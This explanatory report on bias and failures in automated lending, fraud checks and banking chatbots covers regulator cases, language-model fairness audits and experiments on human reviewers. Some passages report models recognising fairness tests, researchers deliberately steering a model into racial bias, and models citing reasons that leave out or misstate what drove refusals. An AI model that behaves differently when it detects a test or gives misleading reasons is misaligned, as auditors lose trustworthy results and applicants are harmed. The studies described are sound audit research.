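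For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services ran regressions on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

The department found that spouses who share their money can have quite different credit records. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Goldman Sachs could explain every decision that had led to complaints to the department, using factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments.

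This shows that the bank did not treat similar applicants differently, but not whether the model overestimated women's risk. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied would probably also have passed a regression that controls for credit characteristics. To detect an overestimate of risk, the department would have needed to compare repayment or profit, but its report doesn't describe such a comparison. The department did acknowledge that past discrimination can affect present scores through income and credit history.

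The Apple Card case also shows how much access to a reviewer can matter. Goldman Sachs re-examined the files of the entrepreneur's wife and of a second woman, whose husband had co-founded Apple and also complained publicly. Within days it raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It may have corrected two mistakes or responded to the publicity. Until then, the bank had made customers wait six months to appeal. American law requires lenders to explain refusals but not low limits, so customers with a low limit had little to base an appeal on.

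Earnest, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, according to the office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement avoided a trial.

*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and Earnest, describes problems with both the lender's models and its staff. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate at the college they had attended. Someone with a good job and no missed payments could get worse terms because other former students of that college had defaulted. The office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. Until June 2023,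 an automatic rule also rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders) before Earnest had assessed whether they could repay.

If the allegations are correct, the underwriters were a poor safeguard. Written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override approvals and prices themselves. They had no written policy on when to do so and did not routinely record their overrides. They could, for example, give a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes, and Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate these decisions.

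Applicants could not always find out why they had been refused. Employees who refused an application had to choose the reason from a drop-down menu, which left out some of the educational variables that the models used. If the true reason was missing, they picked another one. When a model refused an application but did not generate a reason, an employee had to work one out without being able to see why the model had refused it.

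The office also alleges that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, document underwriters' decisions and introduce controls on overrides. The document contains no approval rates or prices by group, so it does not show how large the harm was.

### Bias among human loan examiners

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British lender whose staff made the decisions themselves. The company made small loans, averaging just under £300 for first-time borrowers, at interest rates of about 600%. Loan examiners in its branches interviewed applicants who met a minimum credit score and decided on the spot whether to lend, but could not change the amount or the price.

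The company assigned first-time applicants to examiners by rotation, which was effectively random. It matched foreign-born applicants with examiners of the same background. Because comparable examiners saw similar applicants, the researchers could isolate the people close to the cut-off. Suppose two examiners each see 100 applicants, and the lenient one approves 70 while the strict one approves 60. If the lenient examiner's loans bring in £3,000 more profit, the ten extra loans earned £300 each on average. Comparing this average between groups avoids inframarginality because it leaves out applicants whom both examiners would have approved.

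Among applicants close to the cut-off, immigrants earned the company £570 more than native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. The examiners were therefore refusing immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than some of the applicants they accepted. Dobbie and colleagues found no such difference between women and men. When they instead compared average profits, controlling for applicants' characteristics, the estimated bias was much smaller.

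The examiners' pay probably explains the bias. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell if borrowers defaulted within the first few months, but the company made most of its profit from customers who kept borrowing over the next year or two. Immigrant and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants who would bring in the same long-term profit. When the researchers repeated the test using early defaults instead of long-term profit, the bias disappeared. Prejudice is a less convincing explanation, especially since the immigrants dealt with examiners of their own background.

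In a simulation, a machine learning model that predicted long-term profit removed the bias and raised the company's profit per applicant by 21%. Part of the benefit probably came from predicting long-term profit instead of early defaults. The examiners' choices closely resembled those of a rule that minimised early defaults, so a model trained to predict early defaults might well have refused the same people. Profit also measures only the lender's benefit, and at 600% interest some of the rejected applicants may have been better off without the loan.

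### Who gains from automation?

None of these audits compares the same lender's real decisions before and after automation, so the evidence on whether automation widens gaps is indirect. Replacing staff with a model seems most likely to help applicants the staff had misjudged, such as the immigrants and older people at the British company, as long as the model predicts the right outcome.

The effect of replacing a simple model with a flexible one is less clear for ethnic minorities. Alcarva found a wider approval gap, Fuster and colleagues found mixed results, and Albanesi and Vamossy found mostly favourable ones.

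Women fared about as well as men in Alcarva's approval rates and in the Apple Card regressions, but the online platform charged them more than their risk implied. Black borrowers on the same platform paid more than White borrowers but less than their risk implied. A reviewer could not have guessed either error from individual files. One who assumed that the model overcharged Black borrowers, and lowered their interest rates, would have made the pricing error larger.

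## Which failures in lending, fraud checks and customer service were not foreseen?

Banks test a model on past cases before using it. A good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform on later cases if the economy, the customers or the data have changed since, or if nobody thought to test for the error that eventually occurs.

### When the economy or the applicants change

A lending model learns how the information in applicants' files related to defaults during one period. If that relationship or the mix of applicants later changes, this is called drift.

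The bank in the earlier example earns €600 if a borrower repays, loses €5,400 if the borrower defaults, and rejects applicants whose risk of default is above 10%. It expects to earn €120 from an applicant with an 8% risk. If a recession doubles everyone's odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment), that applicant's risk rises to about 15%, and the bank loses €289 on average on each such loan. The model still ranks applicants in roughly the right order, so its AUC barely changes. To see the problem, the bank has to compare predicted with actual default rates, and defaults take months to build up.

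Drift can also happen in a stable economy. If a lender starts advertising on a comparison website, it may attract people whom other banks have just refused. These applicants could be riskier than earlier customers, even if their files look similar.

The best-known failure of this sort came in 2008. Banks had relied on risk and valuation models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crisis, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker. The article also blames the banks for having too few independent people to challenge the models.

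### Refusals that hide the model's mistakes

A model's refusals can stop the bank from noticing that conditions have improved. Suppose a recession raises the default risk of self-employed applicants to 12%, so the bank retrains its model and refuses all of them. When business recovers, their risk falls to 6%, and the bank would earn an average of €240 per loan if it lent to them. But because it no longer does, its records don't show the recovery, and each new version of the model repeats the old estimate.

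The bank could escape this loop with a trial like the Asian platform's month of approving everyone. If it lent to 400 self-employed applicants, it would see about 48 defaults at the old risk of 12%, but only about 24 if the risk had fallen to 6%. In the first case, the trial would cost the bank about €48,000. In the second, if 1,000 self-employed people applied each year, the bank would give up €240,000 a year by not running the trial. These numbers are invented, and the real cost of such loops is hard to measure.

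### Errors that come from suppliers

A bank's model can also give wrong results because another company supplied wrong data. In spring 2022 Equifax, an American credit bureau, sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks because of a coding error. Equifax later said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. A lender's own model could have worked correctly and still used a wrong score, which would have looked normal to a reviewer.

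Banks that use a supplier's language model face a similar problem when the supplier replaces it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how language models released at different times screened job applicants. According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the racial gap reversed between older and newer models. If the same happened in lending, a bank that had corrected for one bias could acquire the opposite one through a routine update.

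When many banks use the same model, a single error can stop a customer from borrowing from any of them. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 10% of good payers. All five will reject the same good payer in only one case in 100,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but in one case in ten if they share a model and a cut-off.

Real lenders are somewhere in between, since they buy data from the same few credit bureaus but set their own cut-offs. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, cite a survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and 63% of those relied on outside suppliers. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown because these figures don't show how many lenders use the same product.

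Models can differ enough in their approval rates for the choice of model to matter. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models invented loan applications, some deliberately borderline. A Claude Haiku model approved 93.8% of the borderline applications, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B approved 56.0%. An applicant refused by one lender may therefore be approved by another that uses a different model.

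### Frozen accounts and missed alerts

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states through prepaid debit cards. The bank had to investigate when cardholders reported transactions they had not made. After a surge in benefit claims, it began to rely solely on an automated fraud filter for these investigations, according to *Bank of America, N.A.*, a case summary by the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator. The CFPB (2022) order dates this practice from 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021.

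When the filter flagged a cardholder for suspected fraud, the bank concluded that the disputed transaction was genuine and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to their remaining benefits. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, says the regulator alleged that this happened to thousands of legitimate cardholders. The bank also made it hard to unfreeze a card, and referred people to California's unemployment department although it allegedly knew the department was overwhelmed.

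The order came 13 months after the bank stopped using the filter this way. Regulators fined the bank $225 million in total, and the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* estimated that it would also owe customers hundreds of millions of dollars. The failure was foreseeable. The regulator found that the bank "knew or should have known" that the filter would reach wrong conclusions, but it had removed the human investigation that might have corrected them.

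A fraud filter with constant error rates can still harm more honest people when false reports become less common. Suppose 10,000 people report a theft and 2,000 of them are lying. A filter that flags 90% of the liars and 20% of the honest people freezes 3,400 accounts, 47% of which belong to honest people. If only 500 of 10,000 people are lying in a later period, the same filter freezes 2,350 accounts, 81% of which belong to honest people. A bank that tested the filter only in the first period would badly underestimate how often later freezes were wrong.

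In a similar case, U.S. Bank expanded its criteria for freezing benefit cards in the summer of 2020 and allegedly froze tens of thousands of people's accounts, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*. The regulator's *Consent Order* (2023) says the bank failed to give cardholders an adequate way to prove their identity and regain access promptly. U.S. Bank agreed to pay nearly $21 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and a second regulator fined it $15 million.

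Automated checks can also fail by sending reviewers too few cases. In September 2026, American regulators fined the investment firm Merrill Lynch $7.5 million because a risk-score threshold had kept potentially suspicious activity from reaching human investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *Merrill Lynch Fined $7.5M After Its System Flagged Suspicious Transactions* (2026).

An account can be closed because of a bank's policy rather than a model's mistake. In October 2026 a regulator found that nine large American banks had policies that may have restricted services because of customers' political or religious views or their lawful business, according to IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026). A model that applied such a policy correctly would still shut out the customers the policy targeted.

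Customers may have no way to tell why a bank closed their account. Place (2026) reported in *Frozen or stolen?* that Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, is suing Bank of America. Horn says the bank suddenly closed his business account with about $50,000 in it, and that he was still trying to get the money back 18 months later. A model, a written rule or an employee could have led to such a closure.

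### Wrong answers from chatbots

A language model generates likely text, so it can give a customer a plausible but wrong fee or deadline. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been given wrong information about bereavement fares by its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case came to light because the passenger relied on the answer and bought a ticket, and the airline then refused him the refund.

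A bank may never hear about other wrong answers. If a chatbot incorrectly tells a customer that it is too late to dispute a card payment, the customer may give up. A bank that relies on complaints to find errors would miss this one, much as it misses rejected applicants who would have repaid.

Evidence of the legal risk to banks so far rests more on predictions than on actual cases. In the International Bar Association's *Fintech* (2026), the London litigator Matt Hancock predicts that misleading financial advice from AI will become a significant part of his firm's work. The law professor Subhajit Basu compares the danger to the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which British sub-postmasters could not effectively contest the output of faulty accounting software.

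### Do language models treat identical loan files equally?

Researchers can test a language model for discrimination more directly than they can test a lender's past decisions. They submit the same loan file twice, changing only the applicant's race or a detail that suggests it. Any consistent difference in the model's responses must come from that change, so they don't need to know who would have repaid.

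In 2024, Bowen and colleagues used 1,000 real American mortgage applications to test whether large language models treat Black and White applicants differently. In the later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often, and interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher, when the file described the applicant as Black instead of White. The approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. Eight models from three companies showed similar patterns.

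The gaps did not reflect a difference in repayment, since Black and White borrowers fell behind at similar rates among 1,000 whose loans the researchers could follow. When the file stated race, GPT-4 Turbo still recommended an interest rate 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers with the same credit score, debts and loan size relative to the property's value. The difference fell to about 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant, when the file omitted race.

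Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also told the model the applicant's race. With a simple prompt, the recommended interest rate differed by race in 51% of cases. A fuller prompt, which told the model to act as a loan officer, produced smaller and less frequent differences.

Lenders would not normally give a model the applicant's race, but they may include a name or an address. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) replaced the stated race with names that most Americans associate with Black or White people. The gap shrank greatly, to 1.3 points for approvals and 0.10 points for interest rates. When only the applicant's city hinted at race, there was no significant approval gap.

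Tests of newer models have used names and found little or no bias in lending. Vohra and Ravikiran tested models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5) and Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro), and two that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They combined 12 consumer credit files with 40 names and asked each model to rate the applicants, approve or refuse them, and rank them. No difference by race or sex remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. On a five-point scale, files with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White names, a small difference in the opposite direction from Bowen's.

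Newer models don't account for the whole improvement, because GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was already small when it was given only names. Twelve files may also be too few to reveal small gaps.

Another worry is that models behave well because they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank four copies of the same file under different names, the models always ranked them equally. The models also described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias. They almost never did so without being prompted when given a single file, so recognition is a less convincing explanation for the single-file results.

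Agarwal and colleagues found the largest recent gaps by changing the applicant's neighbourhood. They took 8,373 American mortgage applications that real lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each file that placed the home in a mostly White area with a similar average income in the same city region. The files gave the percentage of minority residents in the area but not the applicant's race.

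Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas in New York, compared with 34.0% of the same applications placed in White areas. Its average gap across all states and groups was 12 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for Mistral 7B.

These models are small and fairly old, and the files lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. A bank could also leave out the percentage of minority residents. The study shows that a model can use this percentage as a proxy, but large gaps are less likely in a current model with a complete file.

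### Does telling the model to be fair help?

Bowen and colleagues changed their prompt to tell the model to "use no bias." The instruction eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

Agarwal and colleagues got less consistent results. They told the models in one prompt to ignore the neighbourhood's population and in another to act as fair-lending examiners. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model refused the minority-area version of a file, averaged across states and groups.

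| Model | No fairness instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

A third prompt, which told the models to comply with American fair-lending law, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The researchers used a prompt format that most of these models were not trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. Even so, a bank can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

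A model that passes a fairness test may start to discriminate after the bank adapts it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They found no racial gap in its decisions, but the model's internal calculations still carried information associated with race. Artificially strengthening that information could reverse decisions. The researchers could also make the model discriminate by changing the prompt or retraining a tiny part of the model. Because they were deliberately trying to cause bias, their results do not show how often ordinary changes would cause it, but they are a good reason to repeat the fairness test after each change.

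### Inconsistent answers and misleading reasons

Language models can also treat the same person differently from one attempt to the next. Morla and colleagues sent one model the same request three times, using a setting meant to remove randomness, and got two different decisions. If a model approves a borderline file 70% of the time, two people with identical files will get different answers 42% of the time.

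An auditor can easily mistake this randomness for discrimination. Suppose the auditor submits the same file under names from six groups and compares the difference between the highest and lowest scores with the difference between the scores from two identical requests. Even without bias, the first difference will be about 2.25 times as large on average, because six random scores spread further than two. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft and reported substantial bias. After correcting it, they found no significant group effect in lending, although 12 loan files may have been too few to detect a moderate one.

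The order in which files are listed can also matter. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, which also covered job applicants and medical patients, the first person listed gained an average of 0.11 places out of four. This effect was at least about as large as any effect of race or sex. A reviewer who saw only the final ranking would not know that the order of the files had affected it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stated reasons often leave out what changed its decision, so reviewers who read them may still miss such errors. The study gave seven models 2,500 invented loan applications and varied details such as sex, religion and the tone of the writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When religion changed the decision, the model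 gave it as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one case, it treated the same level of debt as a serious problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other.

The detected effects of sex and race favoured women and minorities. Three models also favoured applicants with better English, by between 2 and 5 points, which could disadvantage immigrants. The researchers used another language model to write the variations, so some variations may have changed more than the intended detail.

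Some refusal reasons in Agarwal and colleagues' study were unfounded. Llama Open Finance cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals in Black areas of Georgia and 45.9% when the same applications came from White areas, although the files contained no credit history. A reviewer could catch this error by comparing the reason with the file. Vague reasons are harder to check. For applications from Hispanic areas in New York, Mistral gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals, against 7.7% for the same applications from White areas. Mistral had the smallest gap in refusals, so auditors who looked only at decisions would have missed this difference in reasons.

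### When an agent can act on an account

An automated agent with permission to move money or block a card can act on a mistake before any reviewer sees it. A reviewer who finds the mistake later may be able to unblock the card, but can't undo a rent payment that the customer missed while it was blocked.

Agents also work in several steps, so small error rates add up. If each of ten steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, almost 10% of tasks will contain at least one error. American Banker warns that mistakes can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. It cites a finding by the software company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. That figure comes from a vendor and describes a compromised agent, so it is a poor guide to ordinary errors in banks.

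Morla and colleagues tested models for fairness with prompts that asked them to reason, simulate a panel or request more information, and found no clear sign that these prompts made group differences larger. But the models never used any tools, so the study could not measure errors that arise from what an agent looks up or does.

Regulators are worried about such systems locking customers out of their accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Regulators Ramp up Scrutiny on Banks* (2026). Banks also have to deal with AI agents they did not build, as Hale reported in October 2026 in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. If a customer has asked an agent to pay a bill, a fraud model may flag the unfamiliar behaviour and freeze the account. If a thief controls the agent, the customer could lose their savings if the account stays open. A fraud model trained on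 how people use their accounts will have had few examples of either case in its training data.

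## Do reviewers correct discriminatory recommendations in experiments?

To stop a discriminatory recommendation, a reviewer has to notice the problem and be willing to override the model. Experiments can test this more cleanly than lending records because the researchers know what bias they built into the model and can compare people who see its recommendations with people who decide alone.

### Accepting too much or too little

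Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount it even when it is right. If automation bias dominates, reviewers will mostly follow the model, so a discriminatory model will produce discriminatory lending, but a fair model will produce fair lending even if the reviewers are prejudiced. If aversion dominates, reviewers will decide much as they would have done alone, and the model will have little effect, whether it is discriminatory or fair.

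We can't tell which tendency is stronger by counting overrides. Suppose a model recommends approval or rejection in 100 cases and is right in 80. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation gets 80 right but corrects no mistakes. A reviewer who overrides 30 cases at random corrects, on average, six mistakes but reverses 24 correct recommendations, leaving 62 right.

One person can also show both tendencies. A loan officer who distrusts young borrowers might accept every red light for 22-year-olds but question those for 50-year-olds. Researchers call this selective adherence.

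The early experiments were on criminal justice and found that an algorithm's advice had a modest effect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that participants in a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In a bail experiment published the same year, Green and Chen found that people who received advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms about both Black and White defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

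A more recent experiment, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), found weak signs of automation bias. People checked the paperwork for default judgments, which a court can grant when a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit. With AI help, their accuracy on one requirement, the date of the last payment, rose from 78% to just under 90%. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its recommendation tended to get slightly fewer cases right than people who worked without it.

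### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, about half from retail banking and half from human resources.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public in the two countries play a trust game, in February 2023, as the study's borrowers. Each was told that a banker might lend them 100 points, that the money would grow to 300, and that they could then return any amount from zero to 300. On average they returned 108. The same people also added up short sums for five minutes, which served as the "job" in the hiring half of the study.

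Gaudeul and colleagues then trained models to predict who would repay well and who would add quickly. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, sex, nationality and an "interview" score from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. It gave a high weight to being a man and a low weight to being German. The "fair" AI was "fair" only in that it left out sex and nationality, and it could still have used proxies for them. The researchers had first tried reweighing the training data, but could not adequately protect both characteristics at once.

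Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. A third of the professionals worked without AI, a third saw the fair AI's recommendations and a third saw the generic AI's. With either AI, the screen showed an overall grade for each applicant, on a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses, and a grade for each characteristic. Under the generic AI, a plus could appear beside "Male" and a minus beside "Female". The researchers had told participants beforehand whether the AI took sex and nationality into account, and that they were free to ignore the AI.

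Bankers earned €4.30 for every 100 points that one of their chosen borrowers returned. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired did more sums.

### A weak influence that still shifted choices

Participants chose the applicant the AI graded higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even when the two applicants were two steps apart, the largest gap the researchers allowed. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, contrary to what Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted.

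Participants would have earned more by following every recommendation:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points returned to bankers, actual choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points returned if bankers had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done for recruiters, actual choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done if recruiters had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

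The bankers did about as well as if they had picked borrowers at random. The generic AI's recommendations were more profitable than the fair AI's, so a banker who corrected the discriminatory ones might have earned less.

Without AI, participants slightly favoured women: the report's regression implies that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared among participants with the fair AI. With the generic AI, choices also moved towards men, but the study's publications differ on how far. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper on the experiment, describes a bias against women. In the full report's detailed results, participants overall still favoured women, but less than without AI, while male participants favoured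 men.

For nationality, the same regression implies that German participants without AI chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian participants did so about 51% of the time. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI left the German participants' bias against Italians unchanged.

It may seem odd that people who largely ignored the AI still absorbed its bias. But a weak influence adds up if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose people follow the AI in one pair out of ten and otherwise choose without regard to it. They will agree with it in all of the first tenth and in half of the rest:

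$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 50\% = 55\%.$$

If the AI always recommended the man, and people choosing alone picked the woman 54% of the time, people using the AI would pick her in $0.9 \times 54\% = 48.6\%$ of pairs. A small bias against men would become a small bias against women. The real generic AI also graded income, education and other characteristics, so it did not always recommend the man.

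### Participants' own preferences

Before choosing, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Men were preferred by 51% and Germans by 60%, and participants tended to prefer their own nationality. Those who stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and this link was about equally strong with either AI or no AI.

That result eases the worry that fair models might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman deserves a 7 and a man a 6, but the recruiter hires the man unless the woman seems at least two points better. An accurate AI reports those scores, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the recruiter might guess 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, and hire her. If this happened often, stated preferences would have predicted choices more strongly when participants had an AI, but they did not.

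The evidence on preferences is weaker for sex than for nationality. In one regression on participants who decided without AI, a stated preference for men or women did not predict their choices. So it is less clear that participants who departed from the fair AI's recommendations were acting on a prejudice about sex.

### Was it algorithm aversion?

In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants passed up advice that would have earned them more, and their own preferences still influenced whom they chose. The paper's introduction, however, describes both problems as relevant.

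Participants may have ignored the advice for reasons other than aversion. They had no record of the AI's past performance, and ignoring an unproven tool can be sensible. In later interviews and workshops, some asked for this kind of feedback. The AI's advantage may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the models graded the same 528 people whose results they had been trained on.

Inattention could also produce a figure close to 55%, since someone who clicks at random agrees with the AI half the time. Among participants without AI, the applicants' characteristics and the participants' own traits and preferences together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Participants also rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told each participant which one they had. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it.

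Participants gave a little weight to both AIs' advice and did not distinguish between them, so neither term fits the results neatly. They lost most of the benefit of the advice and still took on some of its bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Commission team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because reviewers also reduced the effect of the generic AI's bias by ignoring most of its advice.

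### How far the results apply to banks

The participants had to choose one person from every pair, whereas a bank's reviewer usually considers one application at a time and can approve or refuse each. Ignoring the AI also took participants no more effort than following it. In a bank, accepting a recommendation to refuse may take one click, while overriding it may require a written reason and put the officer's name on a loan that later defaults. Real reviewers therefore probably accept more recommendations than these participants did, so the experiment may understate automation bias.

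The trust game also differs from a loan because borrowers in the game could always afford to repay. The amount they returned depended on their honesty or generosity, whereas real borrowers often default because they lose a job or fall ill. The participants saw no past loans, missed payments or debts, so the bankers among them could use little of their professional knowledge.

The stakes were also small. Bankers with the generic AI could have gained an average of ten points, worth 43 cents, by following it, whereas a bank employee may have a bonus or a job at risk. In interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to rely on AI for important decisions, which suggests that higher stakes could lead reviewers to rely more on their own judgement.

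The bias was easier to detect in the experiment than it would be in a bank, because the researchers told participants about it and showed them the grades for sex and nationality. A lender's model is more likely to disadvantage women through proxies. Reviewers who don't react to a minus sign beside "Female" are unlikely to notice the same penalty when it is applied through a proxy.

The main results on discrimination combine bankers with recruiters. Bankers without AI showed no bias by sex or nationality, and bankers said they relied on the AI less than recruiters did. The average shifts may therefore be a poor estimate of how the generic AI would affect bankers' decisions.

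### Real loans and unwelcome explanations

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide on $10,000 loans from a private American lender. If the researchers randomly selected a participant's response, it determined what the lender did, so participants could affect real borrowers. The participants were not bankers. According to the preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), they came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and Chan planned to include 2,500 of them in the main experiment.

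Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one the AI had rated low risk and one it had rated high risk. The AI recommended approving only the low-risk borrower, and a participant could override it by approving both. Half the participants were to receive a fixed bonus, and the other half a bonus only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00.

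Some participants saw an explanation of the risk rating, and others could choose whether to see one. One version of the explanation described the model in general terms, another added the financial reasons for the rating, and a third also showed how race and sex had contributed.

According to Altiorem, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to favour treating the two borrowers equally when the explanation revealed that race and sex had raised one borrower's estimated risk. This 40.6% increase implies that the share rose from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three quarters of participants still accepted the recommendation after seeing that explanation.

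The people who overrode the AI had not necessarily found a mistake. Chan describes the recommendation as profit-maximising, so approving both borrowers meant giving up some of the lender's expected profit to treat them equally. Altiorem reports that the effect remained after Chan accounted for participants' beliefs about the borrowers' future performance. The experiment therefore measured whether people objected to discrimination they knew about, which is easier than detecting it.

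About 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to view the ratings and less likely to view the explanations. Altiorem reports that avoidance of explanations was 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, higher in this group, which implies a rise from about 45% to 54%. The Harvard summary gives an increase of about 10 points for a version that drew attention to checking for fairness.

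To test whether people simply disliked extra reading, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and sex with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance that lets people follow a profitable recommendation more comfortably, without seeing that it penalises someone for race or sex.

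As a rough calculation, suppose an explanation leads an extra 7.4% of the people who read it to override the recommendation. If 1,000 reviewers all have to read it, there will be 74 more overrides. If reading is optional and 46% do so, there will be about 34 more. The number could be lower still if the people who avoid explanations are also the ones an explanation would have influenced.

Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. Chan let participants reduce the earnings of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation and whose bonus depended on repayment. Participants deducted 13.3% of the earnings on average, and the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and sex had affected the rating.

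### Why the two experiments differ

In the Commission's study, by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, while Chan's participants overrode recommendations more often when they learned of discrimination. The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Gaudeul and colleagues measured how often people followed each AI across all pairs, including those where income or education could explain most of the difference in grades. Chan looked at a recommendation that an explanation had linked to race and sex.

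The Commission's data weakly suggest similar resistance. The generic AI gave sex much more weight than nationality, but its grades for nationality influenced participants' choices, while its grades for sex had only a marginal effect. Participants may have objected more to the penalty on women than to the one on Italians, but Gaudeul and colleagues did not test this.

The two experiments also differed in who bore the consequences of a fairer decision. Chan's participants could help the high-risk borrower without refusing the other one, and the lender bore the extra risk, whereas choosing the woman in the Commission's experiment always meant turning down the man. Many bank decisions are more like those in Chan's experiment, because approving one customer rarely requires refusing another. But a bank with a fixed amount to lend would face a choice more like the Commission's.

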